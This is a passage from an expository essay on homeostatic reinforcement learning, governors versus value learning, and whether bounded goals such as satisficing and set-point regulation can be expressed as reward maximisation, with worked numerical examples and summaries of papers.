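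The comparison is also uneven, because the perceptual control agent didn't have to learn what to look at. Ordinary image-processing software found the ball and the paddle, and the agent received the distance between them. Deep learning programs such as DQN start from the pixels on the screen and have to learn that this distance matters. Moore had already criticised perceptual control theory for treating perception as a fairly straightforward series of transformations. The Atari result shows that a task can become very easy once someone has identified the right variable to control, but not how an agent could identify that variable by itself. Neither study used reorganisation, so they don't test Powers's account of learning.

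### The dispute over "The Mind in the Wheel"

*The Mind in the Wheel*, a 2025 series by the pseudonymous bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold, proposes feedback loops as the basis of psychology in general. Each loop, which they call a "governor", responds to one thing, such as hunger, pain or cold, and the governors vote on what to do next. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also writes about neuroscience, agrees in his reply that innate drives exist and that finding out how they work should be a priority, but he thinks the bloggers try to explain far too much with one mechanism.

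Slime Mold Time Mold argue against the idea that the brain assigns values to actions. They imagine a mouse in a cage that is too hot, with a red lever that raises the temperature and a blue lever that lowers it. The mouse tries the red lever, which makes the cage hotter, and assigns that lever a value of −1. It tries the blue lever, which helps, and assigns it +1. It keeps pressing the blue lever until the cage is too cold and the lever's value has dropped to 0. The mouse then presses neither lever, because the red one, which would warm the cage, still has a value of −1.

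A mouse with governors would learn instead that blue lowers its temperature and red raises it. Its "too hot" governor would vote for blue when the mouse was hot, and its "too cold" governor would vote for red when the mouse was cold.

The example is unfair to reinforcement learning, where the value of an action normally depends on the state, as it does for the battery robot. If the mouse's state included its own temperature, the value of each lever could depend on that temperature. Slime Mold Time Mold anticipate this reply and object that the mouse would have to learn separate values for thousands of situations, such as sunny days and days when the laboratory staff are noisy. But the algorithm they suggest for their governors is Q-learning, a standard method that stores a value for each action in each state. Every governor would have its own copy, and each copy would face the same problem.

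Their mouse is attractive because it learns an effect, "blue lowers my temperature", which it can use at once whether it is too hot or too cold. Q-learning on a governor's own error wouldn't guarantee this. While the mouse is hot, the error of its "too cold" governor is zero, so that governor might learn nothing about the red lever. Slime Mold Time Mold raise this as an open question, using the example of someone who learns about campfires on a cold day and meets one again on a hot day. A planner that learns what its actions do and then values the expected results would avoid this problem. Byrnes thinks the brain works roughly like this. In his view, eating a doughnut when hungry and eating one when full are different events, so the brain can give them different values without contradiction.

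Byrnes's account is also better at explaining action before there is any error. For example, someone may choose not to drink now to avoid needing a toilet later. The governor for a full bladder has no error yet, so it is hard to see why it would vote. This is the problem of allostasis again, and a theory of governors could handle it only by letting governors predict future errors. It is also unclear which governor is responsible for learning to spell.

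Byrnes also doubts that the brain's feedback loops are designed as neatly as a thermostat. He describes hunger-related neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, while hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their outputs affect pain tolerance, heat production and the motivation to eat. This is certainly feedback, but no part of it clearly serves as a set point or computes an error. Byrnes points to the term "settling points" for levels that emerge from the balance of such influences. The battery robot with a gain of 0.5 has a settling point at 50 per cent. An observer who saw the charge return to 50 per cent after every disturbance might infer that this was a set point, though the robot's controller doesn't contain that number.

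The theory also has difficulty explaining pleasure. Slime Mold Time Mold hold that correcting an error causes happiness. This explains the pleasure of relieving hunger or cold well, but it explains the pleasure of a beautiful view less well, unless people have a governor that treats seeing too few beautiful views as an error. Byrnes complains that the claim becomes almost tautological once anything pleasant counts as correcting an error. Finding an error to match every pleasure is like finding a quantity that the engineer's switch maximises.

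The two sides are closer on how drives combine. Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that a "gate" blocks weak votes, so slight hunger doesn't make anyone leave the house for a meal. Byrnes thinks the brain compares going out with staying at home, and slight hunger is too weak a reason to go out. But if governors cast votes of different strengths and the action with the largest total wins, the brain is comparing hunger with laziness on a common scale under this theory too. The theory would avoid a common scale only if the votes worked some other way, and Byrnes quotes Slime Mold Time Mold as saying they don't know exactly how the selection works.

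Experiments could in principle settle which governors exist. One proposal in the series is to test whether people prefer iodised salt, as they might if they had a governor for iodine. Byrnes replies that they might have learned to like its taste. Even a stronger preference among people who lacked iodine might come from learning that food containing iodine made them feel better. He would find it more convincing to trace the circuit itself, and thinks neuroscientists have already done so for hunger and, in a 2025 study of rodents, for loneliness.

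## Homeostatic reinforcement learning

A feedback loop corrects a low battery only if an engineer has connected the error to an action that reduces it. If someone moves the charger behind a door, the loop cannot discover that the robot now has to open the door first. Reinforcement learning can find sequences of actions like this, but someone has to decide what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin proposed calculating the reward from the error itself in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), and set out the theory more fully in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). The theory builds on the psychologist Clark Hull's argument, made in the 1940s, that food is rewarding because it reduces a bodily need.

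### Drive and reward

The model describes an animal's internal state as a list of variables, such as its glucose level and body temperature. Each variable h has a set point h\*. The *drive* is a single number that grows as the variables move away from their set points:

D = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the fall in drive that follows it:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose n = 4 and m = 2, and an animal is 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water. Its drive is √(3⁴ + 1⁴), or about 9.06. A meal of 2 units leaves it 1 unit short of each, which lowers the drive to about 1.41 and gives a reward of about 7.6. A second meal of the same size leaves the animal with a surplus of 1 unit of food, so the drive stays the same and the reward is zero.

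| Food deficit | Water deficit | Reward for 2 units of food |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 (a surplus) | 1 | −7.6 |

Food is worth more to a hungrier animal and less to a thirstier one. The animal also avoids risk. For example, if it has a food deficit of 3 units and a water deficit of 1, a certain meal of 2 units gives a reward of 7.6, while an even chance of 1 or 3 units gives 6.5 on average.

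These effects require n > m > 1. If both exponents were 2, the drive would be ordinary distance, and an animal with only one unmet need would value a small meal equally however hungry it was. (The 2011 paper prints the condition as m > n > 2, which would make such an animal value food less as it got hungrier.)

Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments that fit these patterns. When each successive reward takes more work, rats persist for longer before giving up if they are hungrier or the rewards are bigger. Thirst weakens responses for food, and calcium deficiency reduces the appetite for phosphorus. But the modellers chose the exponents to produce these effects, so the fit is only weak evidence for the model.

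### Why maximising this reward limits deviation

The model's central result follows from writing out the return. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, then:

return = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice. For example, D₁ appears once as −D₁ and once as γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives:

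return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the policy with the highest return is the one with the lowest discounted sum of later drives.

Suppose the battery robot gets this reward, with a set point of 60 per cent and deviations measured in tens of percentage points. With one variable and the same exponents, the drive is the square of the deviation, so it is 4 at 40 per cent. If the robot charges twice from there, it receives rewards of 3 and then 1, for a return of 3.9 at γ = 0.9. If it works once before charging, it receives −5, 5, 3 and 1, for a return of 2.66. Working first lowers the charge to 30 per cent, and discounting reduces the return because the loss comes before the gain that cancels it.

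Without discounting, the robot would earn exactly 4 on either route, since the total would depend only on where it started and finished. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why animals discount future rewards. The explanation seems weak, because the need for discounting comes from rewarding *changes* in drive. An agent that received a penalty equal to its drive at every step would have a reason to avoid the detour even with γ = 1.

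The published proof covers paths that end at the set point. The result also holds for endless paths if the drive stays bounded. If a path stops anywhere else, the return contains an extra term equal to the penalty for staying at the final drive forever. By this measure, an animal that dies therefore loses no more than one that stays in the same condition indefinitely. A designer who wants the agent to avoid death has to add a separate penalty or make the drive very high near the limits of the viable range.

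The goal is bounded because drive cannot fall below zero. The return can therefore never exceed D₀, and an agent already at its set point can do no better than stay there. Extra food has zero or negative value to it. But the agent still learns by estimating returns and searching for the policy with the highest return. It has no aspiration level, and even a deviation of a tenth of a unit leaves something to gain. The agent is thus maximising a quantity with an upper limit, though the derivation does not establish that every bounded goal can take this form.

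### Acting before the error appears

Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals respond to a need before they have it. A cue that predicts cold can make an animal shiver until its temperature rises above normal, which increases its drive. In the new model this can be worthwhile. For example, if the cold will lower the animal's temperature by 2 units before it returns to normal, an animal that waits will have a deviation of 2 and a drive of 4. An animal that first warms itself by 1 unit will be 1 unit above normal and then 1 unit below, with a drive of 1 each time. At γ = 0.9 the best amount of warming is about 0.95 units, and it approaches half the expected drop as γ approaches 1.

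Keramati and Gutkin compare the model with a 1980 experiment in which Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of ethanol after a distinctive cue. Ethanol lowers body temperature. The rats' temperature, measured 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes after each injection, fell significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, apparently because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

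In the simulation, an agent could respond to the cue by starting to warm up or by doing nothing, and the ethanol followed an hour later. On average across 500 agents, warming up became more common with training, and the drop in temperature shrank. This matches the pattern in the rats, but a controller that raised its set point after the cue could also produce it. A better test would be whether animals can learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold. The model implies that they can, whereas theories that treat anticipation as a reflex do not. The 2014 paper lists this as a prediction but does not test it.

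### Food that bypasses the mouth

Another old objection to Hull was that food delivered straight to the stomach often fails to act as a reward, although it meets the same need. In a 1952 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats quickly learned to run down an alley for milk when they could drink it, but did not learn to when it went directly into their stomachs.

In 1969, McFarland studied the same question with water. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for a drink. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key began to deliver water, by mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group pecked the yellow key more and more, then less as their thirst faded. The second group never developed the habit of pecking it.

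The model accounts for this by using the *predicted* fall in drive as the reward. The animal predicts from taste how much food or drink will change its internal state. Water that enters through a tube has no taste, so the predicted fall is zero. Using a prediction also avoids a timing problem, since digestion can take hours but dopamine neurons, which are thought to carry the brain's learning signal, respond to unexpected food immediately. The theorem then holds only if the predictions are right on average. Saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy, would be rewarding because the animal wrongly predicts that it will reduce drive.

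Other findings fit the model less well. Keramati and Gutkin hold that animals stop drinking because of the water their bodies receive, whatever it tastes like. In McFarland's experiments, animals stopped after the same total amount of water even when some of it went straight to the stomach. But Ashby's dogs, whose water never reached the stomach, stopped after drinking roughly what they needed. In the model, their deficit would not have shrunk, so drinking should have stayed rewarding until they learned that it had no effect.

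De Araujo and colleagues reported in 2008 that food can be rewarding without signals from taste receptors. Grove and colleagues found in 2022 that mice learned to prefer fluids according to how well they rehydrated them. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) treats the mouse study as possible evidence that taste and later bodily effects interact as homeostatic reinforcement learning proposes. That interpretation is reasonable if animals use the later effects to correct their predictions. The mouse study does count against a simpler version of the theory in which only taste at the moment of drinking is reinforcing.

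The evidence from dopamine is more favourable to the theory. Ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger, excites dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin, which signal stored energy, inhibit them. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to the appetite for salt. Gutkin co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 review, so neither is an independent assessment.

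### Habits that ignore the current need

Slime Mold Time Mold's mouse had trouble because it stored one value for each lever and kept using it after its needs changed. Real animals sometimes have the same trouble. In experiments that Keramati and Gutkin review, habits adjust to a change in a specific need only after new learning. Goal-directed actions adjust once the animal has tried the outcome in its new state. Some automatic responses to cues adjust at once, even in a state the animal has never been in.

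The 2011 paper suggests that a new need affects habits only crudely, by multiplying every stored value by the ratio of the new drive to the old. Suppose a rat learned to press a lever for food when it was 3 units short of food and 1 short of water. Later it is 1 short of food and 3 short of water. Its overall drive is the same, so the habit keeps its full strength, although 2 units of food would now bring no reward. The theorem describes the best possible policy, and an animal or robot relying on habits of this kind could do much worse.

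*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends the theory by describing how the brain might adjust learned values to the body's current state.

### Where homeostatic agents go wrong

An agent of this kind takes its set points as given. If an engineer set the battery robot's set point to 20 per cent by mistake, a perfect learner would keep the charge there, well outside the range the designer wanted. Something similar might explain overeating in animals. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that very tasty food brings a bonus T on top of the fall in drive. If the drive is the squared deviation and a portion contains K units of nutrition, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). A bonus of 4 would raise it by 2 units for a one-unit portion and by 1 unit for a two-unit portion. In simulations that started 50 units below the set point, agents eating ordinary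 food settled at the set point, while those eating tasty food settled above it. The bonus is a hypothesis about why animals overeat, and the simulations show only that it would have this effect.

A set point might also move. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) applies the theory to addiction, and Yoshida and colleagues describe versions of it in which drug intake escalates.

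When an organism has time to seek only food or water, Simon's separate thresholds don't determine which it should choose. The drive function does, but the result depends on the units. Measuring a water deficit in decilitres instead of litres multiplies the number by ten and, with n = 4, its contribution to the sum by 10,000. A designer or evolution therefore has to set the scale for each need.

One extreme need can also reduce the reward for meeting the others. An animal 3 units short of food and 10 short of water gets a reward of only 0.4 for eating 2 units of food. Eating is still better than doing nothing, but an agent that chooses partly at random when values are close would hardly favour it.

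In *Hedonic Value*, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues tested a simulated agent with three internal variables: nutrition, stamina and restlessness. The agent stopped working if its nutrition or stamina left the viable range. How it converted its internal state into reward strongly affected how well it adapted to different supplies of resources and how stable its variables were. They also describe earlier work by Damoulas and colleagues, who used simulated evolution to find ways of valuing outcomes. Only a small fraction of the agents in that work kept their internal variables stable.

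Delay can make the agent overshoot even if it predicts each portion's reward correctly. The taste estimate makes the reward immediate, but the agent also needs to know its current deficit. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and eats one-unit portions, and its internal signal lags two portions behind. After three portions the signal still shows a deficit of 2, so the animal keeps eating and takes two portions more than it needs. It could learn to account for recent meals if they were added to its state. This problem does not arise in the 2014 paper's eating and drinking simulations because the internal state changes as soon as the agent eats or drinks.

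The drive function also has no threshold below which the animal dies. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and will die tonight unless it gets all 3. It should choose an equal chance of 1 or 3 units over a guaranteed 2, but in the model it chooses the guaranteed 2. The 2014 paper acknowledges a related limitation, that the model does not explain why people's attitudes to risk differ between gains and losses.

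Keramati and Gutkin argue that agents can learn to avoid dangerous states without visiting them. An untrained agent moves at random, so it is unlikely to take many steps in the same direction, and each step away from the set point brings a punishment that makes the next one less likely. They simulated 100,000 agents for 1,500 trials, each starting 30 units from the set point and moving one unit at a time. The furthest any agent got from the set point was 61 units. All of them would have survived if death came at 100 units, but at least one would have died if it came at 50. The simulated agents could also always turn back, which an animal in a desert may not be able to do.

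### Deep homeostatic agents

A learner needs a value for every combination of internal and external state. With 100 locations and three internal variables at 20 levels each, there are 800,000 combinations, too many to visit one by one. Deep versions of the model use neural networks to generalise between similar states. Yoshida and colleagues list versions that take images as input, produce continuous movements or run in continuous time. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) is an early continuous-time example. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies a deep version to feeding.

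In one set of simulations that the review describes, agents learned to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food, although nothing rewarded movement itself. Yoshida, the review's first author, led that work and a separate study that ran a homeostatic learner on a physical robot. These demonstrations show that the method works with complicated bodies and inputs, but they do not show that it works better than an ordinary reward designed for the same task.

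To handle several needs, Dulberg and colleagues (2023) gave each need its own sub-agent, which learned separately and competed with the others to choose the next action. This is close to the "governors" that Slime Mold Time Mold proposed. According to the review, the results suggest that this division makes learning more efficient in complex environments. The single drive function may therefore be a convenient way to state the goal but not the best way to learn it.

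The review goes well beyond what anyone has tested. It reports a suggestion that people set financial targets that act like set points, and speculates that the theory could explain how hunger affects parenting and helping. Keramati and Gutkin had said that the 2014 model applied only to rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, which excluded social rewards and novelty. Researchers have since found brain circuits that seem to regulate social contact in a similar way, so this limit may be less strict for social contact than for money.

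### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tests whether homeostatic agents would feed each other. In its simplest simulation, one agent, the Possessor, has food and the other, the Partner, cannot reach any. Each has either high or low energy. At every step the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. An agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step unless it eats, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

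They compared four versions of the Possessor, with 20 training runs each. The first responded only to its own needs. The second could also observe the Partner's energy. The third could not observe it, but had the Partner's drive added to its own at half weight:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

The fourth version had both the observation and the coupling. Only the two coupled versions learned to keep both agents alive. Of these, the fourth was better at passing food when the Partner needed it, while the version with coupling alone passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it.

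Observation alone did not help, which is unsurprising because the Possessor could keep its own energy high by always eating. The run ended if the Partner starved, but a well-fed Possessor lost nothing by this, because stopping at a low drive counts the same as staying there forever. The coupling makes the reward depend on the Partner's hunger too, so a maximiser acts to reduce it. The experiments confirm that an agent can learn to do this, but they do not support the idea that caring about others emerges from self-regulation alone.

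Yoshida and Man set the weight of 0.5 by hand. In the simplest simulation, the exact value may not matter much. When the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, passing food gives the Partner a sure gain and the Possessor a 10 per cent risk of an equal loss. For an agent that looks one step ahead, passing food is therefore worthwhile at any weight above 0.1. If the Possessor's expected loss from helping were larger, the weight would have to be higher.

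They also tested two settings with movement. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and an agent whose energy fell too low could not move until the other fed it. In both settings, coupling again produced helping, and observation alone did not.

A further experiment removed direct access to the Partner's internal state. Each agent displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network calculated from its energy. The Possessor learned to estimate its own energy from its expression, then applied the same method to the Partner's expression. In the five-position world, coupled agents with this training survived for about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average, while agents that only observed lasted about 350. A Partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the observing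 agents had apparently learned to give little or no help.

Both agents used the same network to produce expressions, so what the Possessor learned about its own expressions applied exactly to the Partner's. Yoshida and Man did not test agents with different bodies or a Partner that could benefit from looking hungrier than it was.

### Ranges instead of set points

A battery robot does not need to be at exactly 60 per cent. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes giving artificial agents internal variables with preferred *ranges*, such as energy, temperature, strain on the motors, and uncertainty. The agent pays a cost c when a variable leaves its range, and the cost is subtracted from an ordinary task reward:

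reward = task reward − λc

The weight λ sets how much internal stability matters. The penalty can be zero while the internal variables stay within their ranges, so the agent can concentrate on its task. An agent with a set point instead of ranges would keep correcting small, harmless deviations.

Candia-Rivera presents these equations as a design and does not simulate them. One claim for the design is that it may stop task success from compensating for severe internal instability, but the formula does not guarantee this. The battery robot's original reward had the same form, and its best policy was to drain the battery when the penalty was small enough. The claim would hold only if the weight were large enough for every task reward the agent could encounter, or if leaving the range carried an unlimited penalty.

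An engineer who combined a task reward with Keramati and Gutkin's reward would have to be even more careful. By the earlier derivation, rewarding falls in drive has the same effect on the choice of policy as penalising the agent by 1 − γ times its drive at every step. At γ = 0.99, this penalty is only a hundredth of the drive, so a modest task reward could easily outweigh it.

The proposal also lets the internal state control how much the agent explores. When its internal variables deteriorate, an agent could either stick to what it knows or search more widely. Candia-Rivera cites biological precedents for both and leaves the choice to the designer. A robot that is low on charge should go straight to the charger if it knows where the charger is, but it has to search if someone has moved it.

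## Can every bounded goal be rewritten as a reward to maximise?

Keramati and Gutkin turned one bounded goal, staying near a set point, into a reward. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. If it is true, any goal can be rewritten as a reward, and satisficers and regulators are maximisers with unusual rewards. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal.

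Simple bounded goals are easy to rewrite as rewards to maximise. Simon gave his house seller a pay-off of 1 for a satisfactory offer and 0 for any other, which is already a utility to maximise. A regulator that keeps a battery's charge x near a set point of 60 maximises a utility that peaks there, such as −(x − 60)². *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to do the same for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, by rewarding whichever action the policy prescribes.

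McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove something similar for systems whose behaviour can depend on their whole history. They imagine an observer who explains a system's behaviour by attributing a goal and beliefs about its surroundings to it. For any deterministic system, some combination of goal and beliefs makes its actual behaviour the only optimal one. For example, the observer can always say the system believes that any change in its behaviour would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues suspect that this would rarely, if ever, be a useful explanation of a real agent.

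The hypothesis becomes more informative, and sometimes false, when there are limits on what the reward can depend on.

### Rewards that ignore the past

Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward, which depends on the current state and action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. Suppose the warehouse robot passes two pillars on each trip, and the designer wants it to pass both on the same side, whether left or right. The state records only which pillar the robot has reached. If left–left and right–right are both optimal, then left and right must both be best choices at each pillar. But then left–right is optimal too, so no Markov reward can express what the designer wants.

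*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of sequences of states and actions. It proves that Markov rewards can express many tasks of each kind, but not all. It also provides algorithms that construct a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does.

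*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general version of the pillar example, the task "always go in the same direction". It also shows that no Markov reward makes random behaviour uniquely optimal. For example, choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability can be optimal only if always choosing rock is also optimal.

The engineer's switch has the same problem as the pillars. At 60 per cent, the robot works if its charge is falling from 80 and charges if it is rising from 40. A reward based only on charge and action would therefore have to make both actions optimal at every level between 40 and 80. A robot that alternated between charging and working to stay between 60 and 70 would then earn just as much reward. To reward doing what the switch does, the reward must also depend on whether the robot is in its charging or working phase.

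One remedy is to add the missing information to the state, such as the side on which the robot passed the first pillar. Another is to use more than one reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that a reward with several components can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the pillars, one score could give +1 for going left at the first and −1 for going left at the second, and another could reverse the signs. If the designer requires both scores to be at least zero, only the two routes that take the same side at both pillars qualify. Simon's job-seeker does much the same by setting separate minimums for salary and climate instead of adding them together.

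### What the preferences have to be like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can represent, if a goal is a set of preferences over possible outcomes. According to the summary by Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms for expected utility. In rough terms, the five are:

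- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of C replaces part of each.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
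- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step before two futures shrinks the difference in value between them by a factor of γ.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* shows that without the last axiom, an agent may need a second signal that multiplies its rewards, even if its preferences satisfy the standard axioms and don't depend on the past.

The house seller's two-valued utility works when every offer is certain. But Simon's 1955 rule, which accepts an option only if all its possible outcomes are satisfactory, violates the independence axiom. The rule rejects a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of a good outcome and a 1 per cent chance of a bad one, and it also rejects the bad outcome for certain, so it treats the two options as equally bad. Expected utility could score them equally only if the good and bad outcomes had the same utility. So when outcomes are uncertain,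 Simon's original satisficer isn't maximising any expected utility.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, discuss an objective of this form, under which any chance of a negative return is equally unacceptable. They show that no reward can reproduce it. Their algorithm can still find the best policy for it if the task has a limited number of steps and no discounting. So an agent can maximise this objective, but only by using the whole distribution of returns rather than its average.

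Completeness rules out other goals. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that people may be unable to compare, such as happiness and justice. Someone might be unable to choose between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo, even if the Oslo employer offered another $100. If the person had valued the two jobs exactly equally, the extra money would have decided the choice. A single reward cannot represent this inability to compare the jobs. It can represent a satisficer with a fixed standard, but only one that treats every acceptable job as exactly equal.

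### Adding a running total to the state

Many goals that seem impossible to write as reward maximisation can be written that way if the state includes more information. Ávila Pires and colleagues add a quantity called the *stock* to the state. Without discounting, the stock is a starting value chosen by the designer plus the sum of all rewards so far.

For example, a robot might have to collect exactly three apples, with a reward of 1 for each. If its state includes only its location and the apples nearby, it can't tell when to stop. The designer can instead set the starting stock to −3 and have the agent maximise −|final stock|. Three apples bring the stock to zero and a fourth would take it above zero, so the agent stops at three. With a starting stock of −2, the same trained agent would collect two. In the Atari game Pong, a single agent trained this way could reach various specific scores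 on request.

The goal can then become an ordinary reward. If f(c) is the utility of having a stock of c, the reward for each step without discounting is:

r = f(new stock) − f(old stock)

The first three apples bring a reward of 1 each, and a fourth brings −1. If there is a separate stock for each bodily need, and f measures how close the stocks are to their set points, the reward is Keramati and Gutkin's fall in drive. Other choices of f give other bounded goals. If f counts only shortages, an overfed agent has no reason to make itself hungry. If f penalises totals below one limit and above another, the goal is to stay within a range.

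Discounting complicates this because the new stock is then the sum of the old stock and the reward, divided by the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, an agent that is 3 apples short and collects nothing is 3.33 apples short at the next step. Later apples count for less, so the agent needs more of them to reach the same total.

This approach controls the total, which isn't always what homeostasis requires. A battery robot that started at its set point of 60 per cent could work until its charge fell to 10, recharge to 60, and get a perfect score after ten steps. Keeping the charge near 60 throughout requires a penalty at every step.

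A two-valued utility causes a different problem. Suppose a robot can either deliver one crate and stop, or wait, and it succeeds if its discounted return is above zero. If the crate is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, delivering it after 100 steps gives a return of only about 0.00003, which still counts as success. Waiting one more step is therefore never worse under this utility than delivering now, and a planner that breaks the tie in favour of waiting will wait forever and fail. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe such a failure, and their guarantee for endless discounted tasks excludes utilities with sudden jumps. The tie disappears if the utility penalises the amount by which the return falls short of 1, since waiting one step before delivering would then lower the utility by 0.1.

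Even when a suitable reward exists, it may be hard to write down. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2023 review of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even the most risk-averse of these would give an acceptable score to a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

### What the reward leaves out

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, notes that a modeller can treat an animal's hunger as part of the environment's state rather than part of the agent. Similarly, a modeller can redescribe an agent that chooses its own goals as one with a fixed reward and a larger state. But the two descriptions suggest different calculations. If any of 100 places could be the goal, the larger state has 10,000 combinations of place and goal, whereas an agent that picks a goal before planning only has to consider 100 places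 at a time. Such an agent may also persist with a goal that has stopped being worthwhile, as people often do. The fixed reward would give no reason to expect this mistake.

The redescription can also fail in new situations. Before the crates became heavier, the engineer's switch was maximising average reward. Someone who took that as an explanation would have expected the robot to charge earlier once each crate used more power. Instead, it kept working at 50 per cent charge and left its range. The observer could then choose a different reward that fitted the new behaviour, but only after seeing it.

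The two-valued utility is even less informative about a satisficer. When several options are acceptable, it doesn't determine which one the agent will take, whereas someone who knows the search order can predict that the agent will take the first acceptable one it finds. When no option is acceptable, every option has a utility of 0, so an agent that maximised this utility could pick any of them, while Simon's chooser would widen the search or lower the standard.

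A reward can be the better description of other agents. If someone moves a robot's charger behind a door, and the robot learns to open the door and finds another way round when it is locked, an observer can predict much more by assuming the robot is trying to keep its charge up than by listing its existing routines.

### Where an animal's rewards come from

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), raise a problem for reinforcement learning as a theory of animals. A designer can feed a video game's score directly to an artificial agent, but nothing in nature gives an animal points for eating an apple. The animal only has the apple's taste, and its brain has to work out what that is worth. They call this problem the "reward paradox".

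Evolution could obviously explain why basic needs such as food and rest are rewarding. But a hamburger can lose its appeal because someone is nervous before an exam or has become a vegetarian, and Juechems and Summerfield doubt that moods and moral views are part of the "environment" in any useful sense. They propose that people learn set points for things like financial stability and professional status, and that reward is progress towards them, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. On this view, a school student decides to become a lawyer and then does whatever brings her closer to that goal, rather than comparing the total reward of every possible future.

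Some of their evidence fits both views. In one experiment, people built up a virtual zoo of lions and elephants and were paid according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned two units. People tended to choose the animal they had fewer of, as the theory predicts, but so would anyone trying to earn as much as possible. The brain scans are more informative about how people made these choices, because activity in one region of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much a choice reduced the imbalance, whatever the total number of animals.

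Juechems and Summerfield also cite a finding that taxi drivers tend to stop once they have earned a fixed amount, even on days when customers are plentiful. This is harder to reconcile with maximising income. Juechems and Summerfield accept that set points don't explain everything, since people sometimes eat more dessert when full simply because they like it. The theory also needs to explain how people acquire their set points. Gershman suggests that agents choose goals they expect to go better than their current predictions. Once an agent can predict its success at a goal perfectly, the goal loses this attraction and the agent moves on.

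Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call the reward hypothesis one of three "dogmas" of reinforcement learning, though they admit the word is too harsh. They want researchers to stay open to other ways of describing goals, such as constraints and logical conditions, and to know what they give up by using a reward. The other two dogmas are studying environments more than agents, and treating learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution. Ashby's homeostat only partly fits the last dogma, since it stops changing when it finds a stable setting but starts again if that setting fails.

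Hamidi and Deacon (2025) reply in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, arguing that evolution works without an objective. Organisms only have to meet a "minimal criterion" of surviving long enough to reproduce, and flight, vision and hearing all developed under it. Some evolutionary algorithms copy this by keeping any candidate that passes a test and encouraging variety among the survivors. Hamidi and Deacon report that adding limited resources to the criterion greatly improved the results of one such algorithm. They also suggest that competition between patterns of brain activity could produce new reward functions within an animal's lifetime, but acknowledge that this mechanism is hypothetical.

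A minimal criterion is a form of satisficing, but it can also be written as a reward of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying. The important difference is that nothing in the search calculates which change would raise the score. Hamidi and Deacon don't think evolution explains everything about agents, because selection can only begin once there are things that maintain and copy themselves. They turn to thermodynamics to explain how those things arose.

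### Gambling to survive the night

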